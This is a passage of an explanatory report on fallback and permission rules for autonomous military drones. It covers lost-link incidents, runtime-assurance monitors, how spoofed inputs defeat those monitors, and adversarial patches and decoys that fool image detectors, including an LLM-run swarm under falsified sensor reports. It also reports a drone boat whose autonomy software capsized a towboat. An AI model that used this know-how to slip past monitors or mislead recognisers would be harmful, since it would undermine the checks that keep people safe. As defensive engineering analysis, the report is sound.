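Abort rules end an attack without a new order. A weapon might break off if the camera loses the target, if the recognition score falls below a set value, or if too much time has passed since the operator chose the target. A time limit would help with the tank formation that scatters while a swarm is on its way. But an abort rule can respond only to something the machine measures, so it can't respond to a ceasefire announced after the link went down.

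Human units handle such surprises through commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. Soldiers who lose contact use it to adapt. If the order is to stop a gun from shelling a bridge tonight, a lieutenant who finds the gun gone can see that there may be nothing to attack.

The purpose is harder to put into software. Programmers can encode its consequences, such as an area, a time window, a type of target, an order of priorities and places to avoid. The drone could then choose a new route or give up on a target without contacting an operator. But it would still attack an abandoned gun if the gun matched the description and no rule covered abandonment. An encoded intent covers only the situations its writers thought of, so it works best for narrow tasks in places they know well.

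### DARPA's CODE programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, said its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme was meant to produce software that would help groups of unmanned aircraft cope with weak or broken communications. The software would fit existing aircraft. One person would command several aircraft, instead of each aircraft needing at least one operator.

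In an earlier phase, teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon each flew two real and four virtual aircraft together at China Lake in California. According to GovConWire, the aircraft navigated without GPS, changed formation, and found and engaged ground targets. The programme planned for the aircraft to do this under established rules of engagement, with one human commander supervising.

The tests became harder in 2018. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft standing in for strike aircraft. A human commander gave the aircraft objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut off their communications and GPS for extended periods. The aircraft divided the work, searched, and engaged planned and "pop-up"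 targets behind simulated air defences. DARPA says they "retained mission plan intent" without live human direction.

In February 2019, six Tigershark drones flew at Yuma with up to 14 virtual aircraft. DARPA (2019) reported that they met their objectives in four demonstration runs, during which the team switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. Previously, a drone that lost contact with its operator would revert to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the group could share information and change its plan when a new threat appeared.

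The aircraft could lose contact with the operator and still stay in touch with each other. CODE reduced how much they needed to communicate, but coordination still depended on some messages getting through. An enemy near the group could also attack the links between the aircraft.

The flights showed that several aircraft could replan together without an operator, which earlier lost-link routines did not allow. They are weaker evidence about combat because the targets and threats were simulated, and the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. DARPA's two announcements give no error rates, including how often the group chose a wrong target. Those rates matter because engaging a pop-up target without live direction is the most permissive behaviour in the table.

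DARPA planned to hand CODE to Naval Air Systems Command when the programme ended in 2019. The command had already built a repository of the algorithms and was offering the software to the other services. The Navy has since continued to test autonomous aircraft. *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (Naval Aviation News, 2025) reports that Shield AI flew two jet-powered BQM-177A target drones off California in August 2025. One tested software that turns high-level mission commands into flight controls, and the other added further autonomous behaviours.

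### The Fire Scout near Washington

The software that carries out a lost-link plan can fail. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, from Webster Field in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff, according to FlightGlobal (2010). A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said that a program should have made the helicopter return to the airfield immediately and land.

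The helicopter instead flew 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. It still transmitted a code telling air traffic controllers that it had lost communications, and the Navy stayed in touch with the FAA. The military's air defence command was about to scramble F-16 fighters. Its commander, Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, described the choice in AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) as one between letting the helicopter run out of fuel and hoping it came down in a field, or shooting it down and risking hitting people below. He said the military was "not close" to shooting.

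After about 20 minutes, the operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and brought the helicopter back to Webster Field. It had stayed at least 40 miles from the capital.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week, reports more specifically that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine. The link then stayed down, so the helicopter had no operator and no working lost-link routine. None of these accounts mentions jamming or spoofing. Changing the control station restored contact, which fits a fault on the Navy's side better than an attack, although the accounts don't explain why the link was first lost.

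The Navy restricted flights and wrote a software fix. A Navy spokesman told CBS News (*Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*) that the Fire Scouts had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident. That record offered limited reassurance, because the fault occurred only if a command arrived at one particular moment, and clean losses of contact would rarely expose it. Jamming could produce the same coincidence much sooner, since a link that works for two seconds in every thirty drops 120 times an hour. Testers therefore need to interrupt and restore the link at awkward moments as well as switch it off.

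Other aircraft have failed to carry out their lost-link plans, with worse results. The Register also describes an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that did not follow its safety routine. A US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

### The drone boats off California

In May 2025, a safe response caused trouble even though the machines carried it out. The US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats off California. The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for coordinating groups of unmanned machines. The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 November that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them "dead" in the water. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the Journal's report, says more than a dozen idled.

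The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* carries the Journal excerpt that quotes the report.

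Anduril agreed that software was to blame, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said that a fault had left several boats needing a tow, and that it fixed the fault before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to find such problems. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, from the same month, is mainly about the company's aerial drones and gives no further cause for the boats' stoppage.

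The best-supported cause is therefore a software or configuration fault, though neither the Journal's excerpt nor Anduril's summarised reply identifies the exact fault. Neither mentions enemy or simulated interference. The Journal's wording also makes jamming less likely, since a boat can reject an input only if it receives it. The boats seem to have entered a fail-safe state, which is meant to limit harm after a fault, while they could still receive commands.

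Idling is a sensible fallback for one boat in open water, but in a group each stopped boat becomes an obstacle for the others. The boats also ran the same software, so they could fail together. Suppose each of 30 boats has a 1% chance of idling on a given day. If the faults are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one boat will stop, but almost no chance that a dozen will. If a single shared fault causes them all to idle, the whole group has a 1% chance of stopping at once, and a towing plan based on single breakdowns would be far too small.

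The same problem also appeared that July in a Navy test off California, when one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat struck the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. David Jeans of Reuters reported that the boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

In June, a support vessel was towing a BlackSea drone boat out of harbour when the drone's autonomy software switched on. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted by Isegoria (2026), says that an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept autonomy mode off. The software required the drone to stay 80 metres from every other object, which is normally a safety rule but was impossible to obey while the drone was roped to the towboat. The drone sped away, and its swerving capsized the towboat and threw the captain into the water.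 It then turned back towards them. Another towboat moved in between, and a third rescued the captain.

Jeans's source attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This was a failure to exchange data between programs and isn't evidence of radio jamming. After the June accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently so that people nearby can see what a boat might do.

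If every drone in a group has the same holding point and altitude, jamming could send them all there at once, and they could collide. Planners can give each drone its own altitude and route home before launch. They can't rely on the drones to coordinate by radio, because the jamming may also block messages between them.

Companies and navies keep adding unmanned boats. In October 2026, HD Hyundai and Anduril tested a drone vessel off California that combined Hyundai's ship-control system with Lattice (Naval News, *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Integrated VAone and Lattice USV Autonomy*, 2026). The same month, the US Navy sent an unmanned surface vessel to sea with a carrier strike group for the first time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* discusses what such vessels should do if the ship controlling them is lost. Sinking that ship would cut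 off all its boats at once, possibly thousands of miles from a harbour. If they all idled, they would obstruct the surviving ships, and if they all headed for the same meeting point, they would have to avoid one another without help.

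## When should permissions be withdrawn, and when restored?

A lost link is a clear event that software can react to. Other problems often develop gradually, as when a position becomes less certain or a camera loses its target for a second and finds it again. Designers then have to decide how bad conditions must get before the machine switches to a simpler, more cautious fallback mode, and how good they must be before it switches back.

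Aircraft engineers already have a method for deciding when to withdraw permissions, called runtime assurance. A checked monitor watches a controller that nobody has proved safe, and switches to a fallback when a limit is near.

### How runtime assurance works

The classic version is the Simplex design, a name that dates from 1998. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, break it into four parts:

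1. The primary controller proposes a command. It can be a neural network, other complex software or a human pilot.
2. The backup controller continuously works out a safe response of its own, such as a turn away from a boundary.
3. The monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit.
4. The decision logic sends one of the two commands to the engine and control surfaces.

Builders can then focus their checks on the last three parts, which are usually much simpler than the first. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, but a second controller, which uses the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within that design's limits.

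The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. Suppose the imaginary drone flies at 100 km/h straight towards the edge of its marked area, and its backup is a level turn banked at 30 degrees. It needs room for three things:

- the turn itself: speed² ÷ (gravity × tan 30°) = 27.8² ÷ (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 136 metres
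- a one-second delay before the turn starts: 28 metres
- position error after 60 seconds of inertial navigation: 18 metres

The monitor must therefore switch at least 182 metres before the edge. After 300 seconds of inertial navigation, when the error has grown to 450 metres, it must switch 614 metres before the edge.

The standards organisation ASTM codified the design in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), for unmanned aircraft whose builders want civil aviation approval. The standard adds an "input manager", which checks incoming data for consistency before the monitor uses them. The monitor's trigger threshold comes from predefined bounds, and any violation of those bounds counts as a failure of the whole arrangement.

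In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning of the group that revised the standard. For every condition in which the aircraft will fly, designers need both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can deal with it. If either is missing, they must develop it or rule out flying in that condition. The imaginary drone, for example, might have to avoid large lakes, where camera matching fails.

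### What the guarantee covers

If the monitor, switch and fallback work correctly, the machine stays within the monitored limits whatever the primary controller does. Builders can therefore retrain or replace the AI without repeating the whole safety argument. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantee rests on a mathematical model of the aircraft and fails if the real aircraft differs too much from that model. They add that builders still need some confidence in the primary controller.

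The limits are quantities such as height, speed and distance from a boundary. To check in the same way whether the shape under the net is a gun, a monitor would need a simple, checked program that can tell a gun from a harvester, and builders who had one would not need the unproven recognition software. A monitor can check substitutes, such as the recognition score, the time since the operator chose the target, and whether the object lies inside the marked area, but the drone could pass all three checks and still dive on a harvester. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) makes a similar point about delivery robots, which can travel to the wrong room without breaking any physical safety rule.

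Researchers have started to extend Simplex from control to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) builds on the idea that different algorithms or types of sensor are less likely to share a fault than identical ones. This should catch some recognition errors, but a good decoy may fool both a camera and a heat sensor.

### When the monitor's own inputs are false

Spoofing defeats a monitored boundary as it does any other, because the monitor works from the same false position. The consistency checks described earlier can help, but there is a mathematical limit to what any monitor can do. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves such a limit for systems described by linear equations and applies it to mobile phone networks.

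Suppose an attacker controls *q* of the monitor's inputs, and the monitor does not override the primary controller while the system is well within its limits. With noise-free measurements, the safety guarantee holds if and only if the monitor can still work out the relevant facts from the inputs left after any 2*q* are removed. The factor of two is needed because false inputs can tie with true ones. If two sources each measure the drone's position and one is false, the monitor cannot tell which, but a second accurate source would outvote the false one. When every source measures the position, the monitor needs at least 2*q* + 1 of them.

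The imaginary drone has three position sources (satellite, inertial and camera), so in principle it can tolerate one false source. Over open water only two sources remain, so it can tolerate none. Adding a second satellite receiver would make matters worse, because the spoofer would then control two of the four sources, and a simple vote would go from a two-to-one majority to a tie. The drone would need five sources to tolerate two false ones.

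Designers do better if they know in advance which inputs an attacker cannot reach. Al-Eryani shows that once these trusted inputs are enough by themselves, the number of false inputs among the rest no longer matters. On the drone, the inertial sensors and camera could be the trusted inputs during a radio attack, at least over recognisable ground. But real measurements are noisy, so a slow false drift can still go unnoticed among ordinary errors.

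The guarantee fails abruptly below the threshold, where a safe state and an unsafe one can produce exactly the same readings. Neither better software nor a faster computer can then tell them apart. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) also offers a guarantee against spoofed sensors, but again only if enough good inputs remain and a safe command is available at that moment.

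Designers must therefore choose what the monitor does when it can't tell. A fail-open monitor leaves the normal controller in charge, while a fail-closed monitor switches to the fallback. In one attack that Al-Eryani simulated, a fail-open monitor that accepted the attacker's version of events never switched, and the system left its safe region at step 16. A fail-closed monitor switched at step 5 and kept the system safe. A third monitor checked every state that fitted the readings and switched only when the worst of them came near the limit. It also kept the system safe, but switched at step 13, so it interrupted the normal controller for less time.

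At best, these monitors turn a dangerous failure into a loss of service, and the attacker can still force the fallback at will.

The fallback also has to suit a machine with nobody aboard. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighters disengages when a subsystem it needs has failed, because a pilot is there to fly the aircraft. On a drone without a link, disengaging would leave only the unproven controller to fly it.

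### Oktenli's proposal

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a Simplex layer as a way to limit a learned controller's authority to times when the controller's assumptions hold. Burak Oktenli applies much the same idea to weapons in his 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, but focuses on how to restore authority. His article is one researcher's proposal, not adopted policy.

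In Oktenli's example, a jammed loitering munition correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link flickers back. If a single threshold governs both directions, full permission returns at once, and an enemy can bring that about by pausing the interference. His rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." It has four parts:

1. **Define the evidence for each action.** Before the weapon enters service, its designers and reviewers list what must be true for it to navigate, track, propose an attack or carry one out.
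2. **Treat withdrawal and recovery differently.** When a mandatory condition fails, the permission goes at once. It returns only after good evidence has lasted, an independent source has confirmed it, the operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these.
3. **Tie the permission to the evidence that earned it.** If the target track, position or software version changes before the weapon acts, the old approval lapses. An approval to attack the gun must not pass to a harvester that the camera picks up after a puff of smoke.
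4. **Attack the recovery rule in testing.** Testers try to make permission return too early, and record the permission state throughout.

For the imaginary drone, the first two parts might produce rules like these, which are invented for illustration:

| Action | What must be true | How a lost permission returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fly and record | At least one position source has a known error limit | As soon as a source qualifies |
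| Follow an object | The camera has a steady track | After a few clean frames |
| Attack the gun the operator selected | The track is unbroken, the selection is under 60 seconds old, and two independent sources place the drone inside its area | Five clean position readings in a row; after a broken track or an expired selection, only through the operator |
| Attack anything else | The operator has selected that object | Only through the operator |

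In an earlier essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that a mechanism outside the AI model should enforce such limits, because an enemy who can manipulate the model's inputs may be able to make it ignore its own restrictions. He also wants a high-stakes action to pause for a set time and abort if authorisation has not arrived. This applies fail-closed design to individual actions, but applying it to everything at once would be a mistake, as the idle boats off California showed.

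Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose a related rule in *Assured Autonomy*, drawing on operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. They would expand a system's autonomy only where there is a measurable signal, a control action set in advance, and a named person or body to hand problems to. A drone without a communications link can meet the first two conditions, but it can't hand problems to anyone.

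### Flapping and hysteresis

Permission flapping is rapid switching between permission states when the evidence stays close to a threshold. Suppose the drone checks once a second whether its position sources agree, and during interference each check has a 0.1 chance of passing.

- One clean reading restores permission: 100 × 0.1 = about 10 times in 100 readings
- Five clean readings in a row restore permission: any particular run of five has a chance of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. A hundred readings contain 96 such runs, so the chance that permission returns at all is at most 96 × 0.00001, or about 0.1%

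Under the first rule the drone is almost certain to get a moment in which it may attack, and one moment may be enough.

The second rule is a form of hysteresis, in which the condition for going back is stricter than the condition for leaving. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 to avoid frequent switching. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the warning clears, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition such as a fixed time or a human decision. ASTM's standard lets the monitor return control once the complex function behaves acceptably. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers must prevent frequent switching but do not prescribe a method.

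The 0.1% figure assumes that each reading is independent of the one before, but even ordinary interference tends to come in bursts. If a tenth of all readings still look clean, but each clean reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another, then a run of five or more clean readings will occur about 0.8 times per 100 readings on average. That is nearly a thousand times as often as if the readings were independent.

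The calculation doesn't apply when an adversary controls the timing. The enemy can jam for a minute, then pause for five seconds while the drone collects its five clean readings. Requiring ten readings would only mean a longer pause. A spoofer doesn't need to pause at all, since the false signal is meant to look clean. Persistence therefore protects mainly against chance, and protection against a deliberate attack depends more on Oktenli's other two options, independent confirmation and fresh operator input. The confirmation must come from something the same transmitter can't affect, such as a camera match.

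Slow recovery delays the return of permissions even when the interference really has stopped. If each reading is then clean with probability 0.95, the drone waits about 6 seconds on average for five in a row. If the probability is 0.7, it waits 16.5 seconds on average and flies about 460 metres in that time. That may not matter for a drone with an hour of fuel, but a ship's defensive gun facing a missile 20 seconds away would lose a quarter of its time to even the shortest possible wait, five seconds. Oktenli acknowledges this problem and wants each type of weapon to have its own recovery rule.

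Immediate withdrawal also has a drawback, because it can remove permission when no enemy is present. Under the five-reading rule, the drone has permission only when its last five readings were all clean. If 95% of readings are clean in normal conditions, that is true 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time, so the drone would lack permission for almost a quarter of the flight. At 99% clean readings, it would lack permission about 5% of the time. The proposal therefore works only if the checks are fairly dependable or designers reserve immediate withdrawal for a few serious conditions.

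### A readmission rule for a drone swarm

Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, tested a rule of this kind in simulation. Every five seconds, a large language model decided which of 20 ground sensors three drones should visit to collect data, while an attacker falsified the sensors' reports. If the system had to reject something in more than 60% of the last five slots, a simple scheduler replaced the language model. The model regained control only after three clean slots in a row.

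Under this rule, the fallback needs four bad slots out of five, so an attack lasts about 20 seconds before the model loses control, and the model takes at least 15 seconds to regain it. The slow withdrawal was less risky because the system discarded suspect reports immediately. The same delay would be much too long for withdrawing permission to attack, since the imaginary drone covers more than 550 metres in 20 seconds. Requiring three clean readings also gives weaker protection than requiring five. With the earlier chance of 0.1 per reading, permission could return by luck in up to 10% of 100-reading periods if three are required, compared with 0.1% if five are.

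Homaei and colleagues also measured what the fallback cost. They counted data packets lost and transmissions that failed, averaged over 30 runs:

- no attack, no defence: 40
- attack, no defence: 125
- attack, with suspect reports replaced by the last accepted ones: 224
- the same, with the fallback scheduler: 89

Discarding the false reports almost completely stopped the attacker from controlling the schedule, but the mission went worse than with no defence because the drones were acting on old data. The fallback scheduler more than halved that loss, though it was in use 93% of the time and still did over twice as badly as an undisturbed swarm. How well a permission rule works therefore depends heavily on what the machine does when permission is withdrawn. The comparison doesn't carry over directly to weapons, where a commander may accept many missed opportunities to avoid one wrong attack.

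The rule also missed attackers who caused rejections in fewer than one slot in ten. They never came near the 60% threshold, so the language model stayed in control almost all the time. In this simulation, the other checks kept losses under such an attack to only 8% above normal.

### Does this give the enemy a safe zone?

If jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy can protect a gun by jamming continuously around it. Oktenli raises this objection and gives two replies. First, the enemy will attack links and sensors anyway, and leaving permissions unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Second, the weapon should keep a useful minimum set of functions, which might include navigating, observing, tracking an object, moving elsewhere, passing on data or returning. It could even keep permission to attack some classes of target if several independent onboard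 sensors agree.

The first reply is only partly convincing. The enemy will jam in any case, but the permission rule changes what the jamming achieves. Al-Eryani's result supports the objection, since an attacker who can create the conditions that trigger a system's fallback can always force it.

Slow recovery also means an enemy needs less interference to keep permission withdrawn. Under the five-reading rule, a one-second pulse every five seconds can keep it withdrawn indefinitely, because the drone never collects more than four clean readings in a row. Under a one-reading rule, the same pulses would remove permission for only a fifth of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. He mentions it as a way for an enemy to get permissions restored, but it works equally well for keeping them withdrawn.

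The size of the safe zone depends on which evidence the attack permission requires. If it requires a live link, the zone reaches as far as the jammer can break the link, which was 3.6 km in the earlier example with a 1-watt transmitter. The invented rules in the table do not require a live link. With a 10-watt transmitter, the drone lost its link 1.4 km out and needed another 50 seconds to reach the gun. If the operator selected the gun just before that loss, the drone could finish the attack within the 60-second limit, provided its camera track held and its inertial and camera positions agreed. Jamming the link alone would then not protect the gun. The enemy would also have to break the camera track, for example with smoke, or make the drone lose its position. With the 1-watt transmitter, the remaining flight takes 130 seconds, so the selection expires before the drone arrives and the gun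 is safe from that drone.

The second reply is stronger for a reusable reconnaissance drone than for a loitering munition. A reconnaissance drone that loses permission to direct an attack can still bring home pictures of the gun and bearings on the jammer, which other weapons can use. A loitering munition can pass on little data while the link is down, and if the jamming outlasts its fuel, it is lost without hitting the gun.

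The objection therefore holds only partly. It is weak for a fixed military target that an operator has just chosen, because permission can remain in force on evidence that radio interference doesn't affect. But permission rules do create a safe zone for the unidentified shape under the net, and if it is a gun, it may keep firing. Removing the rules would let the drone attack, but would not help it tell the gun from the harvester.

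## What happens when the AI meets unfamiliar or deceptive inputs?

To tell a gun from a harvester, the imaginary drone relies on an image recogniser, a program that takes in a picture and returns a label with a score. Most recognisers are neural networks. The picture enters as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and each layer of the network combines the numbers from the layer before. Early layers pick out edges and textures, and later ones pick out larger shapes such as wheels or a barrel. The last layer produces a raw number for every label on a list that the builders drew up. A formula called softmax then turns the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

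score of a label = e^(its raw number) ÷ the sum of e^(raw number) over all labels

Suppose the list has three labels, and a picture produces raw numbers of 4 for gun, 1 for harvester and 0 for truck. The gun's score is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 0.94.

The formula only compares the labels with one another, so a score of 0.94 does not mean that the object is almost certainly a gun. Raw numbers of −2, −5 and −6 also give the gun 0.94, although the network found little sign of any of the three. Because the scores must add up to 1, the network will label even a burnt-out bus as a gun, a harvester or a truck. Exaggerated features can push the score higher still. If a fake barrel doubles the raw numbers to 8, 2 and 0, the gun's score rises to 0.997, which may be higher than the score of any real gun in the training data.

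Builders can check the scores against a set of test pictures. If about 94% of the pictures that score 0.94 are labelled correctly, the score can be read as a probability, but only for pictures like those in the test.

A recogniser that searches a wide scene often has another output, called objectness, which rates how likely each part of the picture is to contain an object of interest. The software ignores parts with low objectness, so the drone can fail either by mislabelling the shape under the net or by not registering it at all.

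### When the scene changes by itself

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Much of it happens without anyone trying to deceive the model. For example, snow can cover the fields, smoke can hide half a vehicle, shelling can bend a gun barrel, or the drone can film from a steeper angle than in the training images.

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) treats unfamiliar and deceptive inputs as a data problem. It sets four requirements for data, including completeness and accuracy, and data can fail one while meeting the others. Smoke can make an image incomplete, for example, while a clear image of a snow-covered gun can be complete and accurate but unlike anything in the training set. The report concludes that autonomous systems cannot always perform as well in real use as they did in testing.

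Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trained a detector to find cars in overhead images. On ordinary test images, its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, was 56. When software added fog, rain, snow, autumn colours or changes of brightness to the images, the score fell to 34, even though nobody had attacked the detector. Software effects are cruder than real weather, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide.

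Damaged equipment poses a different problem. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that current recognisers handle fixed categories of military equipment reasonably well, but that judgements such as telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one need more sophisticated models. A drone can therefore waste its warhead on a wrecked gun even when the recogniser has correctly labelled it as a gun.

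The obvious remedy is more varied training data, which armed forces mostly lack. Steckler compares them with Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, whose latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. No army has similar data for a battlefield it has yet to enter. More data can also replace old errors with new ones. When researchers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the cars learned to swerve so hard that they crashed more often.

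According to Steckler, the best object detectors that run on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. Tests of the full-size model may therefore overstate how well the drone will detect objects, even in clear weather.

### Decoys and camouflage

Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat from thermal cameras. A good plywood gun deceives a human observer as well as a machine. Better shape recognition won't solve this, because the copy does look like a gun. The drone needs other evidence, such as engine heat, movement or tracks in the mud.

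Camouflage produces the opposite error, in which the machine misses a real target. Steckler recalls that US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A human guard would probably have noticed a cardboard box crossing a field, but the camera's software had presumably been trained to recognise people walking, not moving boxes. The Marines needed no knowledge of computing to exploit this gap.

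An enemy can also interfere earlier, while the other side is still collecting data. China is reportedly training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting enemy data and exploiting weaknesses in algorithms. Steckler expects adversaries to behave in ways that contradict the training data. For example, if a tank crew parks differently in peacetime than it will in war, the other side's training images will show habits the crew won't follow in war.

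### Patterns made to mislead a model

Researchers have known since about 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output. An adversarial pattern is a design made to disturb one particular kind of model. To a person it usually looks like a patch of odd colours, and a soldier who saw it on a car roof would still recognise the car.

Woo and Lee tested such patterns against their car detector, first by inserting them into images on a computer and then with printed sheets outdoors. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. In the computer test, designed patterns on the car roofs cut the precision score from 56 to 6. Random patterns cut it to 20, so merely covering the roof accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the designed patterns. Their other measure supports this better, since designed roof patterns lowered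 the detector's objectness scores by 73%, compared with 29% for random ones.

The outdoor test used three cars, one grey, one white and one blue. A camera filmed a street from about 40 metres up, and a drone filmed a car park from about 60 metres, producing 7,351 frames in all. The measure was the average objectness score with the sheets in place divided by the average score without them:

- sheets on the roof, street: 0.20 to 0.34
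- sheets on the roof, car park: 0.21 to 0.75
- sheets around the car, street: 0.43 and 0.75

Suppose the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and ignores anything below 0.5. A ratio of 0.34 lowers the score to 0.31, so the detector misses the car. A ratio of 0.75 lowers it only to 0.68, so the detector still finds the car. Whether the same kind of sheet hides a car could therefore depend on the car's colour and the light. Sheets around the car had worked best in computer tests, reducing objectness by 86%, but did worse outdoors, where the angle of view and small errors in placement disturb the effect. Computer tests alone are a poor guide to either the danger or the safety of a fielded system.

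This is thin evidence about military drones. The detector, YOLOv3, dates from 2018, and an enemy rarely fully knows a weapon's software, although a crashed drone might reveal it. The article also cites a 2022 paper by Du, Chen and colleagues for the outdoor figures, so the measurements may be several years older than the article. They do show that a pattern designed on a computer can still fool a detector when printed and used outdoors.

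### Why most detections can be wrong

Even a good recogniser can be wrong in most of its target reports, because real targets are rare. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are guns. If the recogniser detects 90% of the guns and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other objects, it will correctly report 9 guns and raise about 50 false alarms.

- Guns detected: 0.90 × 10 = 9
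- False alarms: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5
- Share of detections that are right: 9 ÷ 58.5 = 15%

If decoys raise the false-alarm rate to 20%, false alarms rise to 198, and only 9 of 207 detections (about 4%) are correct. The recogniser still finds 90% of the guns, so a commander who looked only at that figure would not notice the increase in false alarms.

An enemy using only decoys would need many of them to raise the false-alarm rate to 20%. If the recogniser labels decoys as guns as often as it does real guns, about 175 of the 990 other objects would have to be decoys. With 20 decoys, two for every real gun, the share of detections that are correct falls only from 15% to 12%, because ordinary clutter already causes most of the errors.

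Decoys reduce the share of correct detections more when the recogniser is more accurate. For 90% of its detections to be correct, the recogniser in this example would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the earlier rate. The same 20 decoys would then raise the number of false alarms from about one to about 19, and the share of correct detections would fall from 90% to 32%. Decoys such as plywood guns therefore become more useful to the other side as armies remove ordinary errors from their recognisers.

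Commanders can make detections more likely to be correct without changing the software. If scouts have narrowed the search to an area with 50 objects, 10 of them guns, the original recogniser is right in 9 of 11 detections, or 82%. Even with a false-alarm rate of 20%, it is right in 9 of 17, or 53%. The benefit disappears if satellite spoofing diverts the drone to a different area, where there may be no guns.

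### Recognising that an input is unfamiliar

Engineers have several ways to make a recogniser more cautious. One is out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether an input resembles the training data. In one common version, the software compares the network's internal numbers for a new picture with those for the training pictures, and raises an alarm if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. Engineers might set the threshold so that 5% of familiar pictures trigger the alarm.

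The check works best on obviously strange inputs, such as a picture full of smoke. It is weak against decoys, which are made to look familiar. The network's internal numbers may also leave out the feature that distinguishes a new object, if that feature never mattered in training. The check can also reject a snow-covered gun that the recogniser would have labelled correctly. Builders tune the threshold on unfamiliar pictures they choose themselves, which may have little in common with what the enemy deploys.

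A single alarm is therefore weak evidence, but the rate of alarms over several minutes can be much stronger. If 5% of pictures normally trigger the check and that rises to 60%, the drone has very probably left its operating envelope, the conditions its owners have tested and approved it for. The software can then switch to a fallback without identifying what has changed.

Another approach, called an ensemble, is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose five networks each mislabel 10% of pictures. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, of pictures. But networks trained on the same pictures tend to have the same weaknesses. If all five make the same error on 5% of pictures, such errors are 5,000 times as common as the independent calculation suggests, and the drone gets no warning of them.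 A pattern designed against one network also often disrupts others. Woo and Lee mention ensembles among possible defences but did not test them. Five networks also need roughly five times the computing, a serious burden on a small drone.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee, which makes it attractive for weapons. Instead of one label, the software returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one. A simple version has three steps:

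1. Builders set aside *n* labelled pictures that they did not use in training. For each one they calculate its strangeness, which is 1 minus the score of the correct label.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate *α* and sort the strangeness values from lowest to highest. The value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, becomes the threshold *q*.
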